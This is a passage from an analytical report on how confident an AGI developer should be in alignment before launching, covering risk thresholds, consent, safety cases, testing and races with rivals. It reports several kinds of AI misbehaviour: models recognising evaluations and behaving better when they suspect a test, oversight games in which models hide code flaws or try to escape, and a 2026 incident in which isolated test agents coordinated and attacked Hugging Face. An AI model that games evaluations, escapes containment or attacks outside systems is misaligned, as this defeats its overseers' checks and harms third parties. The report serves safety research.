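Not everyone agrees that people care that much. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied to Bostrom that ordinary people want things that years of life don't measure, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom answered that people also love their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, and that a wish for the world to continue belongs in a separate analysis. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that the choice of ethical view had determined the answer in advance. He said that by the same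 reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality.

Bostrom defended working out what follows from a view that philosophers take seriously, and noted that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. Another commenter cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not judge extinction to be uniquely bad when asked most directly. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if none exist. He is right, and the difference is decisive here, because even modest concern for future people moves the threshold from 19% to about 6%.

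### Reaching AGI quickly and pausing before launch

So far λ has been constant. Bostrom expects the burst of safety progress after AGI arrives to fade as researchers run out of easy problems. In one of his scenarios, AGI is already available and the launch risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first three or four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% from then on. From a starting risk of either 20% or 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which is when the yearly rate drops from 25% to 5%.

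The system may still be unsafe when the builder launches it. If the risk started at 50%, it is still about 26% at launch. The pause is short because safety progress has slowed by then, and further waiting would reduce the risk too little to make up for the existing people who would die in the meantime. Someone who used the 1% threshold would see the same slowdown as a reason to look for better methods.

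Bostrom also asks whether a builder should hurry to reach the point where the fast progress begins. Suppose AGI is five years away, safety improves by 5% a year in the meantime, and the launch risk today is 20%. If the builder could choose freely, the best plan would be to get AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. If the launch risk today is instead 80%, hurrying no longer helps. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

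The case for pausing late is stronger than the case for hurrying. In these scenarios, researchers progress equally fast after AGI arrives whether or not they have had five years to prepare. But they might need those years to develop the theory and tools that let them learn quickly from the finished system. The case for hurrying also depends on their being able to study it safely, which Byrnes doubts for the kind of AI he expects. And the plan works only if the builder does pause, just when investors will most want a return.

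If the world became more dangerous during the pause, the best pause would be shorter, though in Bostrom's scenarios doubling the death rate has a fairly modest effect. He thinks that systems just short of AGI are more likely to raise death rates than to lower them at first, for example by helping people make biological weapons, whereas new medicines need years of trials. Tests during the pause could also show the builder that it should launch sooner or wait longer.

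### Limits from other hazardous industries

Engineers who design a reactor or an airliner have to keep the probability of an accident below a fixed limit, rather than calculate how many extra years of life would make one worthwhile. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (2001), in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, suggests that no industrial activity should impose a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year on a member of the public. Below one in a million, it considers the risk broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for less than one core-damaging accident in every 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Aviation regulators want any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flying hours.

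Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that AI companies also state how much risk is too much. They think companies should use these limits to decide which capabilities call for stronger safeguards, and base everyday decisions mainly on those capabilities, because risk estimates are still unreliable. In their view, regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the limits.

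The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that the limit for human extinction should be far stricter than the one for a reactor accident, because a worse accident should be less likely. He has mentioned figures of around one in 100 million a year. The British guidance, for instance, says that the yearly chance of an accident that kills at least 50 people at one site should be below one in 5,000. That allows one expected death a century. Applying the same allowance to all eight billion people gives a limit of one in 800 billion a year.

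These limits weren't designed for a one-time event like a launch, so a builder has to convert them. If a launch fails, everyone dies, so the launch risk is also each person's risk of death. The British limit for the public allows a launch risk of 0.01% if the whole risk counts against one year, or 0.4% if the builder spreads it over the 40 years that an average person has left. Even 0.4% is less than half the threshold for humanity's survival and about a fiftieth of the threshold for existing people's life-years.

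Industrial risk limits suit a danger that people can't avoid and may not benefit from. They also prevent a company from using hopes of enormous benefits to justify almost any risk. A builder that can double its acceptable risk by promising everyone a longer life has a strong incentive to make that promise.

But very strict limits can make humanity less safe, because a longer wait means more exposure to the background hazard. In the earlier example, reaching a launch risk of 0.01% takes 85 years, and humanity has a 92% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, compared with 95% for the 1% threshold. Reaching a risk of one in 100 million takes 177 years and lowers the chance to 84%.

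Russell's figure therefore makes sense only if the world is otherwise very safe. Under the survival formula, a 0.01% limit is right when the background hazard is about one in 100,000 a year, and a limit of one in 100 million only when the hazard is about one in a billion. People who think that nuclear war or engineered pandemics put humanity in real danger should find such limits too strict. They could also try to reduce those dangers directly, which would make a longer wait safer.

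Bostrom objects to the idea behind strict limits. He names Russell among the writers who compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but prefers to compare it to risky surgery for someone who will otherwise die. Surgeons rightly accept a level of risk that would be enough to close a nuclear plant. But they normally operate only on patients who have agreed, and nobody has asked the eight billion people a launch would endanger.

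### Asking the people at risk

Häggström considers the consent of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable condition for launching AGI. Requiring everyone's consent would, he accepts, amount to a ban, which he thinks might be going too far. He doubts that a majority would accept the risks that Bostrom's calculations allow. He guesses that an average person, asked what risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%. Häggström says that launching anyway, on the grounds that such people are confused about their own interests, would be paternalism of a kind he can't support.

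The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, contains a similar condition. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, were among the first to sign. In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of respondents said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is shown to be safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for stricter rules on AI, and the poll covered only the United States, but the result lends some support to Häggström's guess.

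Neither Häggström nor the statement gives a number for how much confidence is enough. A scientific consensus that something is safe might mean that most experts put the risk below 1%, or below one in a million. Somebody would also have to decide who counts as an expert and how many experts can disagree before there is no consensus. This vagueness helps people with very different thresholds sign the same text, but it leaves a builder unsure when the condition has been met.

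The ban would also apply before anyone had built the system. If Bostrom is right that researchers will learn most from the finished system, they might be unable to reach a consensus about its safety without first breaking the ban. Supporters can reply that scientists could learn a good deal from weaker systems, and that it would be reckless to build something to find out whether building it was safe. A compromise would be to ask for public consent before building the system and again before launching it.

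A more basic objection is that delay also affects people who haven't agreed to it, such as someone who dies of cancer during a 39-year wait. Forum readers disagreed about whether this counts as harm. One called delayed medical progress a missed benefit, while another compared a government that blocks AI research to a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. The comparison is weak when a builder chooses to wait, because that doesn't stop anyone else from looking for a cure. Most people also think that exposing someone to a new danger needs a stronger justification than failing to rescue them from an existing one. Even so, a fair vote would have to include the sick and the old and tell them what they would lose by waiting.

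A majority can be unfair to a minority whether it votes to launch or to wait. If most voters were over 70, they might accept a risk that few 20-year-olds would take, and people who aren't yet born can't vote. A high bar for consent, such as two-thirds support within every age group, would protect the young but also make it easier for a few people to block a launch that would save many lives.

Kulveit raised the issue of consent with Bostrom, objecting that the surgery comparison leaves the decision to a planner and gives the patient no say. Bostrom answered that the patient would presumably make the final choice, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the choice whoever makes it. He added that processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate will probably settle the matter, so it is useful to know which way to push them. This is a fair defence of his research, but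 it is less help to the head of a company, whose private decision may be one of those processes.

A theorist with a secret design can't hold a referendum on it without revealing that it exists. The head of a company can ask for consent without publishing the method, by telling people what the system can do, how risky the company thinks launching it would be, what independent experts think of that estimate, and how much safer the system would be after five or ten more years. No government has a procedure for asking the whole world for consent, but a company whose rivals are years behind would at least have time to help create one.

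## Judging whether that confidence has been reached

A builder who requires 99% confidence in alignment, or 81%, still has to judge whether they have reached it. Nobody has launched an AGI, so they can't estimate the risk from past launches, and experts disagree widely. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence at 10–20%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, considers it negligible.

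*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using such rough and contested estimates when a choice is unavoidable. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Like a builder of AGI, the engineers had no large trials to rely on, but they could explain what worried them. A builder who claims 99% confidence should also be able to explain the reasons for it.

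### Three sources of assurance

Nate Soares of MIRI asks anyone about to launch an AGI what they think they know about it, and why they think they know it. He sorts the possible answers into three groups.

The builder may have checked the system's output. If the system only writes plans, people can read a plan before anyone carries it out. But Soares doubts that they could evaluate any plan that is ambitious enough to matter. His example is a plan containing long strands of DNA that supposedly code for a useful protein factory. Reviewers would struggle to confirm that the DNA does this and nothing else. A long plan will also contain steps such as running experiments and deciding what to do next, so the reviewers would be approving decisions that the system hasn't made yet.

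A builder could also gain confidence by understanding the system's reasoning. If researchers could see which options the system considered and why it chose one, they wouldn't have to predict everything it would do. But developers train these systems instead of designing them piece by piece, and understand little of the reasoning inside. Soares still considers this the least hopeless of the three.

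The last possible source of evidence is a record of success on similar tasks. A system that has done something thousands of times without trouble will probably manage it again. But a launch is the first time that a failure can't be undone, and a system clever enough to be dangerous could probably distinguish a launch from the earlier tasks.

Soares's low opinion of track records depends on his expectation that an early AGI could overpower the rest of the world. He says many of his colleagues expect a slower transition, which he can't picture in any detail. If they are right and systems gain abilities and responsibilities gradually, each step resembles the previous one, so the track record is better evidence. Researchers can also combine sources of evidence, for instance by testing a tool for reading a system's reasoning on cases where they already know the answer. They would still have to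 trust the tool on a system much more capable than any they had tested it on.

Other AI systems could help people check the output. Engels and colleagues tested this with four games in which one language model tried to misbehave and others tried to stop it. In one game, a model hid a flaw in a computer program. In another, it played an AI trying to escape from its company. They then estimated how often the overseers would succeed against an opponent rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. A chess player with that advantage would score about ten points out of eleven.

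The overseers would catch the hidden flaw 10% of the time and prevent the escape 9.4% of the time. They would do best at judging a debate, with a success rate of 51.7%, where guessing would give 50%. These estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted weak system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so a chain of five checks needs a 99.8% success rate at each one to reach 99% overall.

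Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the games are simple and that they told the models to deceive. Their estimates also apply only if the AI is trying to escape. If the chance of it trying is 2%, an overseer who fails half the time lowers the risk of escape to 1%, but the builder still needs good evidence for the 2%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that there is no documented case of a leading developer using this kind of oversight in production.

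### Which mistake to risk

A builder who is unsure whether an alignment method works could reject one that would have worked (a false negative) or trust one that fails (a false positive). A false negative delays the benefits of AGI, while a false positive could cause an irreversible catastrophe. In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Worley (2018) therefore argues that researchers should accept more false negatives in exchange for fewer false positives.

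One way to judge whether a builder has reached that confidence is to rely on as few assumptions as possible, and on those that would do the least harm if wrong. An AGI that settles conflicts between people by looking for objective moral truths could go badly wrong if there are none. Worley prefers a design that leaves open whether such truths exist.

Worley is right that the two mistakes aren't equally bad, but calls the harm from a false negative, rejecting a method that works, comparatively small. If the rejection causes a long delay, that is true only if future generations count for a great deal. A builder who rejects every method is also deciding never to launch.

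### What repeated tests can establish

Bostrom models a builder who has a finished system but doesn't know how risky it is to launch. The risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the builder considers all seven equally likely, so before any test it estimates the risk at 50%, their average. A system with launch risk r passes a test with probability 1 − r, so one with a 1% risk passes 99 times in 100.

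After a pass, the builder multiplies the probability of each level by the chance that a system at that level would pass, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. One pass raises the probability of the 1% level from 14% to 28% and cuts that of the 99% level from 14% to 0.3%. The average risk falls to about 20%. In Bostrom's full model, safety work also lowers r between tests. If r stays fixed, the average is 12% after two passes, 6% after five and 4% after ten. After five passes, a failure changes the estimate more than another pass would, raising it from 6% to 18%.

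On these figures, two passes would satisfy a builder who accepts the 19% threshold for existing people's life-years. A builder who insists on less than 1% could never launch. After 100 passes the average is still 1.06%, and it can't fall below 1% because that is the lowest level the builder considered possible before testing. If the builder had included an eighth level of 0.01%, equally likely at the start, 100 passes would bring the average down to 0.3%. Two builders can therefore see the same test results and disagree about whether to launch, because they started with different ideas of how safe an AGI could be.

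The calculation also assumes that each test provides new information. Running one test ten times mostly shows that the system passes that test. A real test is also unlikely to fail exactly as often as a launch would. Bostrom says tests of the kind he models can usually tell a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but not a 10% risk from a 20% one.

He recommends setting a rule for responding to test results instead of fixing a launch date in advance. The builder launches early if the system keeps passing and keeps working on it if it fails. Testing is worthwhile only if the people in charge would delay a launch after a failure.

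### When the system recognises the test

A system that recognises a test might behave well during it and differently afterwards. If it always recognised tests and always passed them, its passes would reveal nothing, and the builder's estimate should stay at 50%. Suppose that the builder considers this possible but unlikely, and no more likely for a dangerous system than for a safe one. The average risk is then:

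| Tests passed in a row | No chance that it recognises tests | 5% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 22% | 30% |
| 5 | 6% | 13% | 26% |
| 10 | 4% | 12% | 28% |
| 100 | 1% | 25% | 41% |

In the last two columns, a long run of passes eventually makes the system look more dangerous. Even a fairly safe system should fail now and then, so a perfect record becomes evidence that the system recognises the tests. A builder who keeps repeating tests the system might recognise will never reach 99% confidence, or even 90%.

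By 2025, language models could often tell tests from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts of both and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the real test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

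Models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI models not to break rules covertly. One model's rate of covert rule-breaking fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models also mentioned more often that they might be under evaluation. When the researchers altered that belief, the models misbehaved less when they suspected a test than when they didn't. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from recognising the tests.

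Builders can make tests more realistic or keep them secret, though a more capable system will be better at spotting small differences between a test and real use. They can also look inside the system for signs that it suspects a test, then suppress those signs to see whether its behaviour changes. This again requires understanding the system's reasoning, and builders would have to trust that they had found all the signs.

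### The chance that the argument is wrong

Someone may still produce a careful argument that the launch risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives the probability of disaster only on the condition that the argument is sound. A complete estimate includes the other possibility:

risk = (risk if sound × chance it is sound) + (risk if flawed × chance it is flawed)

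Suppose a builder calculates a launch risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument behind the figure is flawed, and a 10% risk of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the calculated risk. Refining the argument until the calculated risk was one in a billion would leave the total risk almost unchanged, while halving the chance of a flaw would nearly halve it.

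A builder who needs only 99% confidence has the same problem if the safety argument is weak. Suppose the risk is 1% if the argument is sound and 50% if it is flawed, and there is a 20% chance that it is flawed. The overall risk of launching is then 10.8%. Even if a sound argument meant no risk at all, the argument would need to be at least 98% likely to be sound for the builder to reach 99% confidence.

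Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in a theory, in the model that applies it to a particular case, and in the calculations. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, understood the physics but used a model that left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the bomb's materials. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

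Experts can also miss a flaw for years. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, ran for five years on a safety report that used the survival of the Moon and stars, which natural particles strike all the time, as evidence that its collisions were safe. In 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so their own survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. They corrected the argument and still found a negligible risk. Another argument in the report had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of failing.

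Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid dropping a pencil, even though no argument is ever certain. Their reasons are that nobody knows of any way a dropped pencil could end the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. By contrast, researchers have described several ways an AGI could cause a catastrophe, and the probabilities they give are far from tiny.

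### Whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to rely on an argument of this kind. Some worried that the explosion might start nuclear fusion in the air's nitrogen, and that the reaction would spread around the world. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the first test, credits the physicist Emil Konopinski with showing that this could not happen. Hours before the test in July 1945, Enrico Fermi was still jokingly taking bets on whether it would destroy the world.

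Konopinski and two colleagues wrote up the calculation in 1946. According to the summary in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, burning air would always lose more energy as radiation than the reactions produced, so a fire could not sustain itself. The three nevertheless called their argument complex, said it lacked a satisfactory experimental basis and recommended further work.

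The famous number appeared later, in a 1959 interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. Compton said he would rather have accepted Nazi rule than risk ending humanity. According to Inside Science and Nautilus, he would proceed only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million, and the calculations came out slightly lower. Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* gives one in three million. Engels and colleagues call the story apocryphal and give three in 100,000, which is 90 times Horgan's figure. Buck probably wrote three in a million, since Inside Science quotes her article directly.

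Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical physicists, didn't accept any such number. According to Time, he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely". When a magazine article revived Compton's figure in 1975, Bethe replied that there had been "no chance whatever".

Compton's figure and Bethe's answer can be reconciled. The 1946 calculation compares the energy that the reactions release with the energy that escapes, which does not give a probability. If the calculation is right, the chance of disaster is zero, as Bethe held. Getting a number requires estimating the chance that the calculation is wrong, and no record shows that Compton did this. The calculation turned out to be right, but in 1954 the same laboratory underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo test.

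In 2025 Engels and colleagues proposed that researchers estimate a similar number for AI, the *Compton constant*, which is the probability that people lose control of a superintelligence. Max Tegmark, one of the colleagues, told reporters that companies should have to calculate it and that feeling good about a system isn't enough. PC Gamer reported that his own calculation put it at about 90%. He hopes that if several companies agreed on an estimate, it would put political pressure on all of them.

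Engels and colleagues also point out that the risk recurs if companies keep launching more powerful systems. With one launch a year and a 1% risk of losing control each time, the chance of still being in control falls to half after 69 years. With a 10% risk, it takes less than seven. A threshold that seems strict for one launch may therefore be much too loose for a series of them.

Requiring companies to publish the calculation would help, because outsiders could see which assumptions it depended on. But the result would deserve far less trust than the physicists' calculation did, because the physicists knew the laws that governed the reactions. In the AI Futures Project post, Kokotajlo notes that nobody has comparable laws linking an AI's training to the goals it ends up with. He adds that SpaceX's Starship rocket blew up in test after test, even though the company had well-tested physics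 and detailed simulations. SpaceX learned from each explosion and tried again, which nobody could do after an irreversible catastrophe.

### Safety cases and outside reviewers

A safety case for a launch starts with a claim, such as that the launch risk is below 1%, and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence that someone can check. For an AGI, the smaller claims might be that there is at most a 10% chance that the system wants to escape control, and at most a 10% chance that it could get past its safeguards if it tried. Multiplying these gives a risk of at most 1%.

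Laying out the argument this way shows that its weakest step is the multiplication, which is valid only if the two claims fail independently. A system that can hide its goals during testing is probably also better than average at getting past safeguards. If its chance of getting past them were 50%, the risk would be 5%.

Some researchers would rest most of the safety case on the safeguards. Their approach, called AI control, uses monitoring and restrictions that should work even if the AI is trying to defeat them, so the builder doesn't have to prove that the system is aligned. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that researchers have published a structure for such a safety case, but that nobody has yet demonstrated a complete one. Some developers, including OpenAI, have made commitments about safety cases (discussed later).

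The people who write a safety case usually want to launch. Ord and colleagues warn that people who hope for a particular answer tend to find it. They recommend using two teams, one to assess the risk objectively and one to argue that it is real, and having them repeatedly criticise each other's work. They also recommend having other people redo the calculations and looking for separate arguments that lead to the same conclusion. A safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, for example, gave three arguments that it wouldn't create a dangerous black hole, each of which would still hold if the one before it failed.

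In the earlier example, a safety argument had a 20% chance of being flawed, which made the launch risk 10.8%. If an outside reviewer who would find half of all flaws finds none, the chance of a flaw falls to 11% and the launch risk to 6.4%. A second independent reviewer who finds nothing lowers the risk to 3.9%, and five in total lower it to 1.4%. But if the other four only repeat the first reviewer's checks, the risk stays at 6.4%. Reviewers need to see the failed tests as well as the successful ones.

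Kokotajlo expects the people running an AGI project to have arguments as momentous as the Manhattan Project's about whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, "only with fewer calculations and more speculation". He thinks they will want to believe they haven't been taking enormous risks, and that officials may keep outside experts away for fear of leaks.

### The danger of testing

Testing takes the builder time, and it can also harm others. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. An investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, published in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and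 that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

The attack ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it three days later. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. The attack happened during a test meant to show how dangerous the agents were, though it wasn't an irreversible catastrophe. Builders can't assume that a system is contained because it hasn't been launched, or that they would notice an escape in time to stop it.

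A builder should count this danger when it decides how much to test. Suppose that, in the version of Bostrom's example where the system can't recognize tests, each test also has a 0.1% chance of letting the system cause an irreversible catastrophe. For a system that passes every test, the combined risk from testing and launching is lowest, at 4.3%, after about 17 tests. By 100 tests it exceeds 10%, even though the launch itself looks much safer. Better containment would allow more testing, so a builder should work on containment before it builds the full system. It should also start with weaker versions, so that it can learn something about its tests and safeguards while an escape would probably still do limited harm.

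## How rivals change the required confidence

A developer with a rival close behind can't simply wait until its system is safer, because the rival may launch first. If the rival's system would be more dangerous, waiting carries a risk that the absolute thresholds leave out. A relative threshold includes that risk, so it requires less confidence when rivals are close or careless.

The developer needs three estimates. Let q be the chance that a rival builds and launches first if the developer waits, p the chance of a good outcome if the rival does, and v the chance of a good outcome if nobody rushes. Waiting then leads to a good outcome with probability qp + (1 − q)v. The developer should go ahead only if its own chance of a good outcome, a, is higher:

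a > qp + (1 − q)v

Suppose v is 0.95, humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch in the earlier example, where the builder required a 1% launch risk. If the rival has a 50% chance of a good outcome, the developer needs to be 86% confident when q is 0.2, but only 59% confident when q is 0.8. A developer who is 70% confident in the same system should therefore wait in the first case and launch in the second.

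| Rival's chance of a good outcome (p) | Bar when q = 0.2 | Bar when q = 0.5 | Bar when q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

A careful rival hardly lowers the confidence in alignment that a developer needs, even if that rival is very likely to build AGI first. A developer that wants to justify a low threshold therefore has to show that its rivals are dangerous as well as fast.

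If the rival is as safe as the developer, p equals a, and the condition reduces to a > v for any q below 1. As long as waiting would make the launch safer, the developer gains nothing by rushing and would only change who causes a catastrophe. The whole case for going first therefore depends on the developer being safer than its rival or preferring its own success to the rival's.

### When every developer uses the rule

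Imagine two developers whose systems each have a 60% chance of a good outcome. Each rates itself at 70% and the other at 50%, and both put v at 95%. Going ahead looks right to each of them once q is above

(v − a) / (v − p) = (0.95 − 0.7) / (0.95 − 0.5) ≈ 0.56

Both then go ahead, and whichever finishes first gives the world a 60% chance, compared with 95% if both had waited. Their arithmetic was correct, but each overestimated its own chances by ten points and underestimated the other's by ten. With accurate estimates, neither would have rushed at any q below 1.

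Their estimates of q can also be self-fulfilling. If each puts q at 0.4, both wait. But if one buys more computers as a precaution, the other may raise its estimate to 0.6 and go ahead, and the first will then be almost certain that its rival is racing. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* describes this kind of misreading, in which one side's reasonable hedging looks like aggression to the other.

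The United States overestimated a rival in this way in the 1950s. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet production of long-range missiles. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of them as early as 1959, and the Americans hurried to build their own. In 1961, when the United States had 40, it learned that the Soviets had four. An AI company that exaggerates its progress to impress investors may have the same effect on its competitors.

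The simple rule also assumes that a developer that rushes will win. If the rival is rushing too and each is equally likely to finish first, rushing prevents the rival's launch only half the time. In the example, rushing then looks worthwhile only if q is above 0.71, rather than 0.56.

Overrating one's own safety is harder to correct, because a developer knows its own precautions in detail and sees little of anyone else's. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan cites the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI, who, as he reads them, have each defended racing on the grounds that their own company would handle AGI more safely. They can't all be right, so the unilateralist's curse applies here too.

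A developer can allow for this by moving its estimates closer together. If each developer moved both figures halfway towards 60%, it would rate itself at 65% and its rival at 55%, and would go ahead only if q were above 0.75. How far to move the estimates depends on the evidence. A developer can keep more of the gap between them if outsiders' tests of both systems show its advantage than if it relies on knowing that its own staff are conscientious.

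### Whose values the rival's AGI would serve

A rival's system could work exactly as the rival intended and still produce an outcome the developer considers bad. This possibility lowers p even if the rival's engineers are excellent.

Suppose a rival's system has a 70% chance of obeying the rival. A developer who would be content with whatever the rival did sets p at 0.7, and with q at 0.8 the required confidence is 0.75. A developer who thinks there is an even chance that the rival would use an obedient AGI to dominate everyone else sets p at 0.35, which lowers the required confidence to 0.47. The systems are the same in both cases, but a developer who is 70% sure its own is aligned would wait in the first and launch in the second.

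The rival can reason in the same way. If each side has a 70% chance of controlling its AGI and fully trusts itself to use it well, but expects the other to abuse an obedient AGI half the time, each will go ahead once q is above 0.42. An outsider who trusts each side only as much as its rival does would give both a 35% chance of a good outcome and want both to wait.

That outsider's distrust is reasonable. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a forum post, argues that the first aligned AGIs will probably follow their owners' orders, partly because people who run AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to humanity's. This applies to the developer doing the calculation as much as to its rival. When the developer discounts p for possible misuse, it should ask how much a stranger would deduct from the developer's figure.

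### Whether being first prevents later disasters

This report has so far assumed that a successful launch ends the danger. For that to be true, the first AGI would have to prevent harm from the next developer's system, which may still be misaligned, and stop anyone from ordering an obedient system to do something terrible.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* doubts that the owner of the first AGI would stop everyone else's projects. If AGI improves gradually, the owner couldn't just switch those projects off, but would have to sabotage them, probably by hacking, and then watch for new ones. This could fail or lead to nuclear war, so many owners wouldn't dare to try. More and more people would then control AGIs capable of improving themselves, until somebody ordered one to hide, build up its strength and attack. The author thinks that whoever attacked first would probably win, so even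 peaceful owners would have reason to fear waiting.

A commenter replied that these claims conflict. If a surprise attack can defeat everyone, the first owners could use similar means to stop later projects. If stopping them is too difficult, an attacker couldn't keep control for long either. The author answered that an attack might succeed but do terrible harm, in which case decent people would put it off while ruthless people went ahead. That answer works only if the first owners are too scrupulous to act and also fail to agree on a gentler way to limit AGI. The author later expected the first owners to try to stop others despite the risk, and hoped they would enforce a moratorium and share the benefits widely.

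The post's more hopeful comparison is with nuclear weapons, which nine countries have without destroying one another. The number of owners matters a great deal. If each later AGI project has a 5% chance of causing a disaster that the first system fails to prevent, the chance of avoiding every such disaster is 81% with four projects and 60% with ten.

A developer that says it is 70% confident usually means only that its own launch has a 70% chance of going well. If an aligned first system prevents later disasters 80% of the time, the overall chance of a good outcome is 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56. That is below the 0.59 required when q = 0.8, so 70% confidence no longer justifies going ahead.

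This comparison is fair only if p and v already allow for later disasters. If they don't, the developer has to reduce them too, and if all three fall by a fifth, the decision stays the same. It may also be right to reduce only p, because a rival that won by rushing would face the same later projects, while developers who had all waited might have agreed on how to deal with them. The bar is then 0.51, and a developer at 0.56 should still go ahead. The doubt about later disasters therefore weakens the case for rushing most when the developer would struggle to control what came next but its rival would not. A small company racing against a government may be in that position.

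### How much safety to trade for speed

A developer also has to decide how to divide its people between safety and speed. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, another forum post, derives a condition for moving people from safety to speed in a race between two developers.

Let f be the developer's chance of winning, s₁ the chance that its own AGI would be safe, and s₂ the same chance for its rival. A safe AGI is worth A to the developer if it wins and B if the rival wins, and an unsafe one is worth nothing. The developer wants to maximise

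f × A × s₁ + (1 − f) × B × s₂

A small move towards speed raises f and lowers s₁. It is worth making only if

(relative fall in s₁) / (relative rise in f) < 1 − (B × s₂) / (A × s₁)

The right-hand side is the proportion of value that the developer loses, on average, if the rival wins. Suppose the two are equally likely to win, the developer's AGI has a 70% chance of being safe and the rival's has a 50% chance, and the developer doesn't mind whose safe AGI comes first. The right-hand side is then 0.29. Moving enough staff to raise the developer's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, a relative rise of 10%, is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance that its AGI is safe by less than about two percentage points.

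If the rival is just as safe, the right-hand side is zero and the developer should not give up any safety for speed. If the rival is safer, the developer should move people to safety work and accept a lower chance of winning. But if the two are equally safe and the developer considers the rival's safe AGI only half as good as its own, it will give up about 3.5 points of safety for the same gain in speed.

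Developers often say that they must cut corners because a rival is reckless. The post's author accepted a commenter's correction to the analysis of this case. The analysis assumes that copying the rival's priorities would raise the developer's chance of winning to 50% and reduce its safety to the rival's level, with both changing steadily as the developer shifts its priorities. The developer should then move towards speed only if its chance of winning starts below 25%, and should stop when that chance reaches 25%.

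For example, suppose a developer that is 80% safe has a 10% chance of beating a rival that is 40% safe. If the developer changes nothing, the chance of a good outcome is 44%. If it lowers its safety to 65% to raise its chance of winning to 25%, the chance of a good outcome rises to 46%. If it copies the rival completely, that chance falls to 40%, which is worse than changing nothing, so even a very reckless competitor justifies giving up only a limited amount of safety.

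Another commenter thought the strongest pressure comes from revenue. Companies profit from each slightly better model and use the money to build the next, so they compete in hundreds of short rounds instead of one race. A company that wouldn't give up any safety to reach AGI might still give some up in every round to earn revenue. The formula leaves out this motive, which is probably a large part of companies' real motivation.

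### What rivals know about each other

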